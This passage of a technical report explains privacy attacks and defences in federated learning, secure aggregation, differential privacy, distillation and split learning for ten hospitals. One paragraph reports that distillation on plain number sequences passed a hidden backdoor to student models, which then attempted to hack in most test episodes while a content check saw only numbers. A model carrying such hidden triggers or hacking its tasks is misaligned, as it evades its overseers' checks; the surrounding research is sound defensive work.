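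The coordinator cannot know in advance which thresholds separate the patients, so it refines them from round to round. It also changes the last layer at random between rounds. This changes the mixture of records from any slice between two thresholds that contains several patients, while a slice with one patient always gives a multiple of the same record. By comparing rounds, the coordinator can certify that it has separated the patients, which earlier attacks could not do.

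When the model's first layer had 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a participant's records from a US census income dataset in 11 rounds, with no false records. An earlier method needed 20 rounds even with an ideal setting. After four rounds, it had nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones that the attacker could not distinguish from them.

These findings do not contradict those of Valadi and colleagues, because the two teams studied different set-ups. One studied an honest coordinator, images and deep networks, and the other a dishonest coordinator, tables and a fully connected network whose first layer takes the records as direct input. The hospitals have to plan for the worse result, because their requirements assume a malicious coordinator. Neither team tested the set-ups between these two cases, such as an honest coordinator with thousands of public X-rays.

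Guo and colleagues consider attacks through altered models impractical because participants can detect them. In the attack by Diana and colleagues, all neurons of the first layer have the same weights and differ only in their biases, which a simple check would reveal. The rigged network also responds to only one combination of features, so its accuracy should drop sharply. Each hospital should test every classifier it receives on its own labelled images, and compare a fingerprint of the file with the other hospitals to confirm that all received the same one. These checks reduce the risk but don't remove it, because Diana and colleagues made the weights of the later layers look realistic, and a future attacker may disguise the first layer too.

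### Text

Text leaks more readily than images. A language model stores one row of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and in the simplest design it uses a row only when that word appears. After training on "patient denies chest pain", only those four words' rows change. Anyone who sees the update can list the words without any search, then look for an order that reads well and fits the rest of the update.

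Extra local steps don't hide this list, because under plain gradient descent the rows of unused words don't change. A phone's update could reveal that its owner typed a particular surname or the name of a drug. In many models the output layer uses the same table, so every row changes a little, which makes the list harder to read.

A malicious coordinator can do more. Diana and colleagues cite two attacks from 2023 that use altered language models. One targets selected passages and is designed to work however many users' updates the coordinator adds together.

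### Adding updates without seeing them

Most of these attacks are easier when the coordinator can see each hospital's update. The coordinator needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation shows it nothing else. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, trace the method to a protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017.

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have the updates 5, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts.

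| Hospital | Update | Mask A–B (20) | Mask A–C (−4) | Mask B–C (9) | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 | −4 | | 21 |
| B | 7 | −20 | | +9 | −4 |
| C | 1 | | +4 | −9 | −4 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The coordinator receives 21, −4 and −4. It can learn nothing about the individual updates from these numbers, but they still add up to 13. In practice the hospitals use whole numbers that wrap around at a limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range. Each pair of hospitals agrees on one short secret, and both expand it into the same long list of random numbers, so they don't have to send each other 11 million masks.

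If C's connection fails before it sends anything, the coordinator has 21 − 4 = 17, but A and B's updates add up to 12. The extra 5 comes from the two masks that C's message would have cancelled. To prepare for this, each hospital splits its secrets into shares beforehand and gives one share to each of the others, so that a fixed number of them, say seven out of ten, can rebuild a missing hospital's secrets.

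That repair would let a dishonest coordinator claim that C had dropped out, collect C's masks, and use them to unmask a message from C that had actually arrived. Each hospital therefore adds a further private mask and shares that too. The others reveal a hospital's pairwise secrets if it dropped out, or its private mask if it did not, but never both.

The coordinator might then lie, telling some hospitals that C is missing and others that it is present. With a threshold of seven, it would need seven answers of each kind, or 14 in total. Two colluding hospitals could each give both answers, but the eight honest ones would give only one each, which makes 12, so the attack fails. A threshold of seven also lets up to three hospitals drop out of a round. The hospitals must know one another's keys from a source other than the coordinator, which could otherwise invent participants and outvote the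 real ones.

With ten hospitals, the computation is negligible, since each expands nine secrets into masks in about a second per round. With 10,000 phones, each would have to generate 110 billion random numbers for a model of this size, so protocols for phones pair each one with only a small random group of others. Traffic increases moderately, by a factor of 1.73 in Bonawitz and colleagues' calculation for 1,024 participants with about a million 16-bit numbers each.

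Masks limit how updates can be compressed, though. If every hospital sends only its largest 1% of changes, the positions differ, and the masks no longer cancel unless everyone masks all 11 million positions. Rounding to 4 bits still works because ten 4-bit numbers add up to at most 150, which fits in 8 bits. An upload would then shrink from 44 MB to 11 MB.

### What the sum still reveals

Summing the updates of only a few hospitals gives little protection, since colluding hospitals can subtract their own updates from the total. Changes in who takes part reveal more. If ten hospitals take part in one round and nine of them in the next, the difference between the two sums is roughly the missing hospital's update, because updates usually change slowly between rounds.

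Secure aggregation does not stop the attack on tables either. The sum of the hospitals' gradients is the gradient over their pooled records, so a coordinator that rigs the model can in principle separate single patients in the sum, as it would in one hospital's update. It needs more rounds because the pool holds more records, and it no longer learns which hospital a patient attended. Rounding the updates may spoil the precise arithmetic the attack relies on. Diana and colleagues leave testing the attack against privacy protections to future work.

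The shared classifier itself also leaks information, because every hospital receives it after each round and secure aggregation does not limit what it has memorised.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

The masks stay secret only if each pair of hospitals uses a secure method to agree on its short secret. The 2017 prototype used P-256, a standard elliptic curve with 256-bit keys. Anyone who can compute private keys from public ones on that curve can rebuild every mask.

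On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It referred to recent discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly confirmed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public.

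Experts disagree about which algorithms are affected. The NSA asked operators to list where they use several methods, including every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will distrust website certificates that depend on P-256 authorities, according to *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* that Google did not explain why it singled out that curve.

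A coordinator can store today's public keys and masked updates and remove the masks once it has a working attack on the key exchange. Because patient data stay sensitive for decades, the hospitals should now agree on their secrets with ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard, combined with elliptic-curve key exchange as a second safeguard. ML-KEM's keys are about 1 kB instead of 32 bytes, which adds negligible traffic among ten hospitals.

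Anthropic found a quantum attack on some problems about lattices, the regular grids of points that ML-KEM relies on. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, judges that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards after reviewing the results.

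The review group adds that the attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured block in the lattice. That size is fixed at 256 in ML-KEM but is usually many thousands in homomorphic encryption, another way to add updates without revealing them. The result is therefore a greater concern for homomorphic encryption, although the attack would still need a large quantum computer. Splitting secrets into shares depends on no unproven assumption, so no amount of computation can break that part.

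### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits what the sum and the finished classifier reveal. In each training step of the standard method, DP-SGD, a hospital clips each image's gradient, shrinking it to a fixed length C if it is longer, and adds up the clipped gradients. Random noise from a bell curve is then added to every number in the sum.

Clipping alone would not protect the patient in the linear model, because it scales all three numbers in the gradient equally. With the bias gradient included, the gradient (30, 70, 0.5) has a length of about 76. Clipping it to a length of 10 gives (3.94, 9.19, 0.066), and dividing the first two numbers by the third still gives an age of 60 and a blood pressure of 140. But clipping ensures that no image can shift the sum by more than C, and the hospitals can use this limit to work out how much noise they need.

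If the noise has a standard deviation of z·C in each round, the total loss over T rounds is

ρ = T/(2z²), which implies ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

For ε = 2 and δ = 0.000001 over 100 rounds, z must be about 27. Averaged over 100,000 images, the noise is only 0.00027·C per parameter, but across all 11 million parameters it has a length of 0.9·C. The true average gradient can be no longer than C and is usually much shorter. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new direction each round, but it will be slow and the model will be less accurate. If the hospitals train only adapters with 1/32 of the parameters, the length of the noise falls to 0.16·C, and traffic falls too.

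The calculation assumes that each hospital sends one summed gradient per round. If a hospital takes several local steps first, clipping no longer directly limits an image's total influence, so the hospital has to add noise at every step. A phone can take any number of local steps and clip only the final update, because the unit of protection is the whole phone.

### Who should add the noise

Let s be the standard deviation of the noise needed to protect the sum. A trusted coordinator can add this noise once. If nobody trusts the coordinator, each of the n participants must add noise with standard deviation s to its own message. Independent noise partly cancels, so the total noise has standard deviation √n · s, which makes the average √n times noisier than with a trusted coordinator.

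Secure aggregation lets the participants divide the noise among themselves. Each of the n participants adds noise of size s/√n. This would protect a single message only weakly, but the coordinator sees only the sum, which has noise of size s. Everyone adds a little more in case some participants drop out or reveal their noise to the coordinator.

| Who adds noise | Ten hospitals | 10,000 phones | What participants must trust |
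|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator, once | s | s | The coordinator |
| Every participant, for its own message | 3.2 s | 100 s | Only themselves |
| Every participant, with secure aggregation | s | s | The masks and all other participants |
| The same, if up to half may drop out or collude | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | The masks and half of the participants |

The last row suits the hospitals, since two colluding hospitals and three drop-outs make five. With that setting, if someone later breaks the masks, each hospital's message would still carry noise of 0.45 s, so its patients' guarantee would weaken from ε = 2 to about 4.7 instead of disappearing. The guarantee also holds if the coordinator rigs the model, because the hospitals clip and add noise whatever parameters they receive.

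### What protection costs in accuracy

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested DP-SGD against gradient inversion on a simple image task. It greatly reduced the quality of the reconstructions but moderately reduced accuracy. A variant they tested, which replaces the noise with a penalty term during training, kept the classifier accurate but failed to stop the reconstruction, so a method described as private still needs testing against an attack.

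Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, explain why part of the accuracy loss persists however long training lasts. Near the best solution, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise stays the same size and keeps moving the model. Under their assumptions, the upper limit on the remaining loss is proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the noise. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, which preserves the direction of improvement, and they report a better balance of privacy and accuracy on photos and chest X-rays. Their method defends against reconstruction, a narrower aim than differential privacy.

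Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known system in everyday use. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, describes more than twenty word-prediction models that Google trained on users' phones with clipping and noise. It reports high accuracy and values of ρ between 0.2 and 2. The formula above converts these to ε between about 4.5 and 16 for each phone, with δ at one in ten billion. Google's server adds the noise, so the guarantee limits what recipients of the model can learn, but not what Google itself could see. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation.

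These values are far above the hospitals' limit of 2, though they cover everything a phone contributes, not just one record. Google reached ε = 2 in 2025 with VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, but it trained the model in its own data centres and counted each passage of 1,024 word fragments as a record. Its developers compare its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The hospitals have a much easier task, with ten possible answers, and can start from a network pretrained on public images. This greatly helped private training on CIFAR-10, but medical images differ more from the public photos used for pretraining than CIFAR-10 images do.

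## Sharing knowledge: exchanging model outputs on common inputs

A hospital that sends a model update has to protect 11 million numbers, although its partners mainly need to know how its model would classify an image. In federated distillation, the hospitals exchange only their models' logits on the public images.

### One round, step by step

Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, set out the procedure that most later versions follow. For the ten hospitals it works like this:

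1. Each hospital trains its own classifier on its private images.
2. It runs the classifier on the 5,000 public images and sends the coordinator ten logits for each.
3. The coordinator averages the hospitals' logits for every image and sends back the averages, called the consensus.
4. Each hospital trains its classifier on the public images to imitate the consensus.
5. It trains for a few more passes on its own images and returns to step 2.

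A common form of the loss combines the doctor's label y with the consensus:

loss = (1 − α) · (−ln p(y)) + α · τ² · Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c).

Here p is the classifier's probability for each diagnosis c, q is the consensus probability, and α balances the two terms. In the second term, the temperature τ softens both sets of probabilities, and the factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients that result. Unlabelled public images use only the second term. Suppose two hospitals give an image the logits (4, 0) and (0, 2) for two diagnoses. The average is (2, 1), which softmax turns into 73% and 27% at τ = 1. A classifier that assigns 50% to each diagnosis has a loss of 0.11 on this image, compared with zero for one that matches the consensus.

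The hospitals can use different architectures because the third logit stands for the third diagnosis in every network, whereas parameters have no common meaning across designs. A large hospital could run the 11-million-parameter classifier and a small hospital one a tenth that size, and neither has to disclose its design. Each keeps its own classifier at the end, though the coordinator can train a shared one on the consensus.

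Li and Wang tested ten participants, each with a different network. Average accuracy rose by 20% over what participants achieved alone and came within a few per cent of the accuracy from training on pooled data. But in the evenly split tests each participant had only 18 private images, which left much room for improvement. A hospital with 10,000 images would probably gain less.

### What the logits add to the traffic

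In each round a hospital sends 5,000 × 10 × 4 bytes, or 200 kB, of logits and receives the same amount. Over 100 rounds this comes to 40 MB, compared with 8.8 GB for sharing models. If the hospitals first have to download the public images, that adds 500 MB, but the total is still about a sixteenth of the model traffic.

Traffic now depends on the number of classes rather than the size of the model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, *Optimized Federated Knowledge Distillation with Distributed Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports 16.2 MB per round for FedMD and 75.3 MB for federated averaging with a compact network, a 4.65-fold saving. With 5,000 public images and more than 2,200 classes, the logits would be larger than the hospitals' 44 MB model. Language models produce even larger outputs because they score every word fragment in their vocabulary. With a vocabulary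 of 100,000 fragments, the full scores for a single 1,000-fragment passage take 400 MB.

Some distillation methods save no traffic. In FedDF, participants upload their whole models, and the coordinator averages them and refines the average by distillation on unlabelled data. In the same CIFAR-100 test, FedDF sent 79.3 MB per round, more than federated averaging. *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (2020) places it closer to federated averaging for that reason. FedDF may need fewer rounds, but it is a form of model sharing, with the same privacy leaks, because the coordinator receives every model.

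This difference is hard to see in the literature. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* found that 38 of the 51 studies it reviewed assert that distillation saves communication, but only nine report bytes. Most of those that analysed communication in any depth counted rounds, which leaves out message size.

### The public set

Distillation transfers only the knowledge that shows up in the models' outputs on the public images. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) measured this in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, while preparing a study of leaks. Ten clients held 40,000 CIFAR-10 photos between them, and the public set came from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. FedMD clients first train on the labelled public photos, while clients in DS-FL, a similar method, use the public photos without labels.

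| Clients' mix of classes | Alone | DS-FL, matching photos | DS-FL, other photos | FedMD, matching photos | FedMD, other photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 55% | 71% | 70% | 77% | 72% |
| Uneven | 46% | 68% | 66% | 75% | 68% |
| Very uneven | 23% | 45% | 44% | 61% | 50% |

The mismatch lowered DS-FL's accuracy by at most 2.6 points and FedMD's by up to 11. Much of FedMD's drop is therefore probably due to losing 10,000 useful labels, not to weaker distillation. The hospitals' public images have no labels, so the DS-FL columns are the better guide for them.

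CIFAR-100 is still a mild mismatch, since both sets contain small photos of everyday things. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a larger mismatch in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*. Their clients learned to read house numbers, reaching 71% accuracy when the public images also showed house numbers and 54% when the public images were CIFAR-10 photos of animals and vehicles.

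The hospitals can detect a poor match without labelling any images. If the consensus puts nearly every public image under one or two diagnoses, those images carry little information about the other eight. Another sign is that a hospital's classifier gets worse on that hospital's own patients each time it imitates the consensus, then recovers only to the level it reached alone. Li and Wang saw brief drops in successful runs too, so one bad round is weak evidence of a poor match. They recommend larger batches during imitation and fewer passes over the private data afterwards.

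When no suitable public set exists, participants can make one. Of the 51 studies in the review, 39 used generated, synthetic or mixed inputs. The most common tool was a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Deep inversion starts from noise and adjusts it until a trained classifier assigns it to the desired class and the statistics in the classifier's normalisation layers are close to those stored during training. If the generator or classifier depends on private data, so do the inputs, and the hospitals need to apply the same safeguards as for synthetic records before treating them as public. Alternatively, participants can choose more carefully from existing public data. Xiao and Liu (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Federated Distillation with Domain-Aware Proxy*, select it by domain so that the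 models cope better with unfamiliar data.

*FedHe* (2021) needs no common inputs, because participants send logits collected while training on their private data. A hospital that sent one average list of these scores per diagnosis would send 400 bytes. The paper claims that sharing these logits does not invade privacy, but the average for the rarest disease would cover only about ten patients.

### Outputs on random inputs

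*Distributed Subliminal Learning*, published in October 2026, replaces the public dataset with random inputs. The coordinator sends every participant the same model. Each participant trains it on private data, runs it on the random inputs and uploads the outputs. The coordinator regenerates the inputs from an agreed seed, trains the shared model to reproduce the outputs, and sends out the new model for the next round.

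Outputs on random inputs can be enough to recover the average of two models, as an example with two parameters shows. The shared model starts with parameters (2, 1), multiplies its two inputs by them and adds the results. Training moves the parameters to (2.5, 1) at hospital A and (2, 2) at hospital B. The hospitals then run their models on two random inputs unrelated to any patient. On (3, 1) they get 8.5 and 8, which average 8.25. On (1, −1) they get 1.5 and 0, which average 0.75. The only parameters that produce both averages are (2.25, 1.5), the average of the two models.

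In a deep network, very different parameters can produce the same outputs, so this calculation fails in general. But if all participants start from the same parameters and change them only slightly, the outputs change almost in proportion to the parameters. The paper proves that, near the common start, imitating the outputs recovers the weighted average of the participants' updates, except for changes that don't affect the outputs on the random inputs.

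The main tests used 20 participants with similar data. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, the participants trained only the last layers of a pretrained network. Upload sizes are totals for all participants, in GiB (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB).

| Test | Federated averaging | FedMD | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.3%, 2.4 GiB | 92.4%, 0.030 GiB | 96.8%, 0.27 GiB |
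| CIFAR-10 | 66.3%, 15.0 GiB | 40.3%, 0.003 GiB | 56.3%, 0.11 GiB |
| Tiny ImageNet | 68.1%, 0.73 GiB | 45.7%, 0.15 GiB | 63.8%, 0.10 GiB |

The method nearly matches averaging on digits, an easy task, but is ten points less accurate on CIFAR-10. With 65,536 random inputs per round instead of 4,096, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose to 63.0% and the upload to 2.1 GiB, still a seventh of what averaging needed. FedMD's tiny upload on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that it is efficient, because training stopped once accuracy no longer improved, and FedMD stopped early after failing to learn.

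The table also omits downloads. Each hospital would upload about 21 MB over 100 rounds but download 4.4 GB, because the coordinator sends out a full model in every round. FedMD reduces both uploads and downloads.

Random inputs also have to suit the network. Independent random pixels worked best for a plain fully connected network on digits. On CIFAR-10, with a network built for images, such pixels gave 18% accuracy even with 65,536 inputs, compared with 63% for blurred noise. That network assigned most of the unblurred noise to a few classes, which is also a sign of a poor public set.

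Researchers disagree about how much shared initial weights matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires them, because teacher and student must translate internal changes into outputs in the same way. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between language models with different initial weights, sizes and architectures. Shared initial weights make transfer easier to explain but may not be necessary. Every test of the random-input protocol used them, so hospitals with different classifiers cannot yet rely on the protocol.

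### Language models that teach through numbers

The same paper combined specialised language models in a single exchange. Three participants each trained a copy of a seven-billion-parameter model, one to prefer cats, one pasta and one maple trees. Each then asked its copy to continue 40,000 sequences of random numbers, and the coordinator trained a fresh copy on all the continuations. The score was the rise in how often a model named the preferred thing. The combined model scored 94.6%, the specialised ones 97.5%, and a plain average of the participants' adapters 87.8%. Each participant uploaded 1.6 to 2.5 MiB, at most a thirtieth of the size of its adapter.

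The second experiment was harder. Ten participants each trained a smaller model on 4,000 school maths problems, then sent 12,000 number sequences.

| Model | Correct answers | Upload per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | none |
| One participant alone, on average | 58.9% | none |
| Average of ten adapters | 10.8% | 35.3 MiB |
| Trained on the number sequences | 32.2% | 0.72 MiB |

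Surprisingly, the number sequences taught some arithmetic reasoning. But the combined model kept less than half of what a single participant had gained alone, so no participant would have had a reason to adopt it. The comparison with adapters also favors the number sequences, because the experiment did not include stronger ways of merging adapters. Averaging each of the adapters' two tables separately does not average their products, which may explain part of the merged adapter's collapse.

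Exchanging model outputs can transfer harmful behaviour as well as skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Such training also passed on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. Students trained only on numbers attempted to hack in 58.3% of test episodes. A coordinator checking the sequences for suspicious content would see only numbers.

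### Copying a participant's model

Hospitals that choose distillation to keep their classifiers private may be disappointed. Wan and colleagues devised the Adaptive Model Stealing Attack for a semi-honest coordinator that knows neither the participant's architecture nor its data and does not choose the public images. It does what any student in distillation does, but with one participant as its teacher:

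1. For each public image, it combines the participant's logits from the last four rounds, giving later rounds slightly more weight.
2. It trains a network of its own on the public images to reproduce the combined logits.

| Public images | Participant's own accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, like the private data | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Unrelated photos from CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 53.8% |
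| Unrelated photos from Tiny ImageNet | 51.1% | 53.5% |

The coordinator's copy was as accurate as the participant's model even when the public data were unrelated, though that model was then much weaker. Unrelated public data therefore make the stolen model less valuable but do not prevent the theft. Equal accuracy is also a loose measure of copying, because two models can be equally accurate and still classify individual images differently.

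How much this matters depends on what the participants want to protect. A company that sells its model loses its product. The ten hospitals already plan to give the finished classifier to outside clinics, so a copy alone does them little harm. But a coordinator can query a copy as often as it likes and use it to prepare attacks on the patients' records.

Wan and colleagues also propose a defence, FedLP. Before each upload, the participant draws one random number and tries adding it to the score of each class in turn. It keeps the version that would most disturb the training of a copy, and applies the same shift to all public images. When the copy's accuracy was 70% on handwritten characters, participants lost about eight points less accuracy with FedLP than with ordinary noise.

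The loss of accuracy is still large. On house numbers, limiting the copy to 61% accuracy lowered the participants' own accuracy by 12 points, to 59%, so the copy was still at least as good as the original. A coordinator could probably also remove a constant shift in one class by comparing that class's average score from round to round, but the test did not include an attacker who tried this. FedLP has no differential privacy guarantee.

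### Finding patients in the logits

Shi and colleagues attacked the private records directly, using a coordinator that follows the protocol but chooses the public images, as FedMD and similar methods allow. To learn whether a certain patient's image was in a hospital's training data, the coordinator adds that image to the public set and checks how confidently the hospital's classifier labels it.

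Shadow models would need training data like the hospital's own, which the coordinator lacks. If the hospitals' data are similar, the coordinator can compare the hospital's scores with those of the other nine instead. Otherwise, it can train copies of the hospital's classifier on the remaining public images. The copies behave like the original on unfamiliar images but lack much of its extra confidence on images the original memorised.

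The attack with copies identified 35.8% of DS-FL's CIFAR-10 training images at a false positive rate of 1%. The audit formula then gives an ε of at least 3.6, well above the hospitals' limit of 2. The attack identified 20.9% against FedMD, and it was weaker when clients had very uneven data. These networks had only about 4,000 training images each, which encourages memorising.

A hospital can refuse to score any public image that also appears in its own training data. In one test, this precaution cut the success rate of the attack that uses other clients for comparison from 20–22% to about 4.5%. The rate stayed above the 1% expected from guessing because the coordinator could still learn from copies or slightly altered versions of the image.

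The logits also expose a hospital's mix of diagnoses. If the coordinator averages the predicted probabilities over a balanced public set, diagnoses common in training come out too high. For clients with similar mixes on CIFAR-10, the largest error in the estimated share of any class averaged two to four percentage points. Reconstructing images is harder, but *Breaching FedMD* (2023) describes an attack that recovers them from paired logits. Wan and colleagues note that the attack depends on public data related to the private data, which hospitals also want for accuracy.

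Language models also leak training data through distillation. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025), attackers who saw only the student could identify the teacher's training data, with an AUC about 70% of that for attacks on the teacher itself. Smaller students leaked less but performed worse. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied students that learn from a teacher's reactions to text the students generate. New text from the student exposed which records the teacher had received, even when the student's loss on fixed reference answers gave little sign of it.

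### Do fewer bytes mean less leakage?

Supporters of distillation often treat its small messages as a privacy benefit, with some justification, since logits cannot reveal more than the model that produced them. Shi and colleagues also judge that leakage appears less severe than in ordinary federated learning, though the attacks they compare used different datasets.

But the amount of traffic is a poor measure of how much leaks. When Shi and colleagues halved the public set from 10,000 images to 5,000, the traffic also halved, while the share of training images that the attack found fell only from 32.0% to 29.3%. When Wan and colleagues cut the traffic to a thirtieth by using one exchange instead of 30 rounds, the stolen copy of the participant's model still reached 62.5% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the original.

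One round of logits is large enough to reveal which images a hospital used, since a list of which 10,000 it used out of 20,000 candidates takes at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kB, and one round of logits is 80 times as large. The size of the uploads does limit how many images could be reconstructed, because 20 MB cannot hold more than 200 images of 100 kB each. But it doesn't protect a single bit of information, such as whether a particular patient's image was used.

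### Protecting the exchange

The coordinator needs only the sum of the hospitals' logits, so the masks that hide model updates work here too. Each hospital would mask just 50,000 numbers, and the coordinator could not copy one hospital's classifier or infer its mix of diagnoses. The consensus would still depend on every hospital's patients.

One patient's image can change a classifier's scores on all 5,000 public images, and nobody knows a useful limit on the size of those changes. Adding noise to the logits therefore gives no simple ε, whereas noisy voting, a form of result-sharing, limits each model to one vote per image. The hospitals can instead add noise with DP-SGD while training on their private images, which also protects everything they later compute from the classifier.

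Shi and colleagues tried this with DS-FL. A little noise reduced the share of training images on which the attack succeeded from 15.8% to 2.9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 59% to 49%. Even then, ε was above 10,000, which makes the formal privacy guarantee meaningless. At ε = 231, accuracy was 21%.

The hospitals would face a similar problem. If they share models with secure aggregation, they can spread the noise for ε = 2 over 100,000 images, which gives it a length of 0.9·C, where C is the clipping limit. In distillation, each hospital trains its own classifier and can spread the noise over only 10,000 images, so the noise has a length of 9·C, while the average gradient has a length of at most C. Training only adapters would reduce the noise to 1.6·C. Averaging the logits cancels some of the resulting errors, but it cannot recover what none of the ten classifiers learned.

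## Sharing knowledge: splitting a network between parties

In distillation, hospitals compare their classifiers on public images. Split learning doesn't need public images. Instead, each hospital runs the first part of the network on its own patients' images and sends the resulting activations to the coordinator, which runs the rest, so every message contains information about a particular patient.

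### One training step on both sides of the cut

Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, describe several versions for medical institutions. In the simplest one, the hospital and the coordinator choose a cut layer and repeat four steps for every batch:

1. The hospital runs its images through the layers up to the cut and sends the activations and the labels to the coordinator.
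2. The coordinator runs the remaining layers and computes the loss.
3. The coordinator updates its own layers and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
4. The hospital uses that gradient to update its layers.

Suppose each side has one parameter. The hospital multiplies its input, 3, by its parameter, 2, and sends 6. The coordinator multiplies 6 by its own parameter, 0.5, and predicts 3, but the label is 5. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient with respect to the prediction is 3 − 5 = −2. The coordinator multiplies this by its parameter and returns −1. The hospital multiplies −1 by its input and gets −3, the same gradient that one computer holding both parameters would compute. However, a coordinator that knows the hospital's parameter can recover the input by dividing 6 by 2.

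The U-shaped version keeps the labels at the hospital. The coordinator runs only the middle layers and sends its output back. The hospital runs the last layers, computes the loss and sends a gradient to the coordinator.

Split learning mainly reduces the computing that participants have to do. With 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues report 0.15 trillion operations per client, compared with 29.4 trillion for federated learning. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) found it about as accurate as federated learning on five health datasets.

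### Averaging the hospitals' layers

If ten hospitals take turns training, each passing its layers to the next, nine are always waiting. In split federated learning, they train at the same time. The coordinator trains one copy of the later layers on the activations from all ten, and after each round the hospitals average their own layers, as in federated averaging. Client drift then directly affects only the hospitals' layers.

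This version sends both activations and the averaged part of the network, and both depend on patient data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) analyses differential privacy separately for each. A patient's total ε has to include both.

After training, the coordinator holds most of the classifier and the hospitals hold the rest. Unless they combine the parts, a hospital also has to send activations for every new patient, so the leak continues as long as anyone uses the classifier.

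### Different facts about the same patients

Vertical federated learning is for parties that hold different information about the same people. Vepakomma and colleagues give the example of a radiology centre with images and a pathology centre with test results. Each centre runs its own first layers on its own data. A server joins the two sets of activations for each patient, runs the remaining layers and sends each centre the gradient for its activations. Averaging models would not work because the two networks take different inputs.

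The parties must first find the patients they have in common. Cryptographic matching can hide the patients they don't share, but each centre still learns which of its own patients visited the other. Both centres also have to take part in every later diagnosis. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* that real-world use remains limited because the data that organisations have differs from the data that researchers assume.

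### Traffic depends on the cut

An image classifier with 11 million parameters might produce 200,704 activations (64 × 56 × 56) per image after an early layer. They take up 0.8 MB, eight times the size of the image file. The returned gradient is just as large, so one pass over a hospital's 10,000 images takes 16 GB, and 100 passes take 1.6 TB. Sharing models takes 8.8 GB. Split learning with this cut would exceed the hospitals' 10 GB limit during the first pass.

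Cutting the network at a later layer reduces the traffic. With 256 × 14 × 14 values at the cut, 100 passes take 400 GB. With 512 values, at the final layer, they take 4.1 GB, or 41 MB per pass. But the coordinator then trains only the last 5,130 parameters, and the hospital does almost all the computing, which the split was meant to avoid. If the hospitals also average their layers in each of 100 rounds, this adds nearly 8.8 GB of traffic and exceeds the limit again.

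Split learning's traffic grows with the number of images, while federated learning's grows with the size of the model. Vepakomma and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100. With 100 clients, split learning used 6 GB per client and federated learning used 3 GB. With 500 clients, each holding a fifth as many images, split learning used 1.2 GB per client and federated learning used 2.4 GB.

*LightSplit* (2026) compresses activations by projecting them onto a smaller set of randomly chosen directions. It cut traffic by a factor of up to 32 and kept 97.3% of the original accuracy. The same reduction would cut the hospitals' 1.6 TB to 50 GB, which is still too much.

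### Recovering images

The 200,704 activations at the early cut outnumber the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image, so they have room to store the whole picture. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes two ways to recover the image. The attacker can adjust a trial image until its activations match the ones received, much as in gradient inversion, or train a second network to turn activations into images.

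Ma and colleagues cite work that reconstructed data from activations after two or three convolutional layers. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) used the trained-network attack on medical images in split federated learning. The reconstructions looked most like the originals when the activations were unprotected, and two of the three variants of a defence that obscures the activations made them visibly worse. The attackers trained their network on real pairs of activations and images. A coordinator would have to make such pairs from public images and a copy of the hospital's layers.

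The 512 values at the last layer cannot store every pixel, but they are enough for membership inference. A coordinator that has the hospital's layers and a suspected patient's image can compute the image's activations and look for a match among the activations it received.

### Why a language model keeps its input

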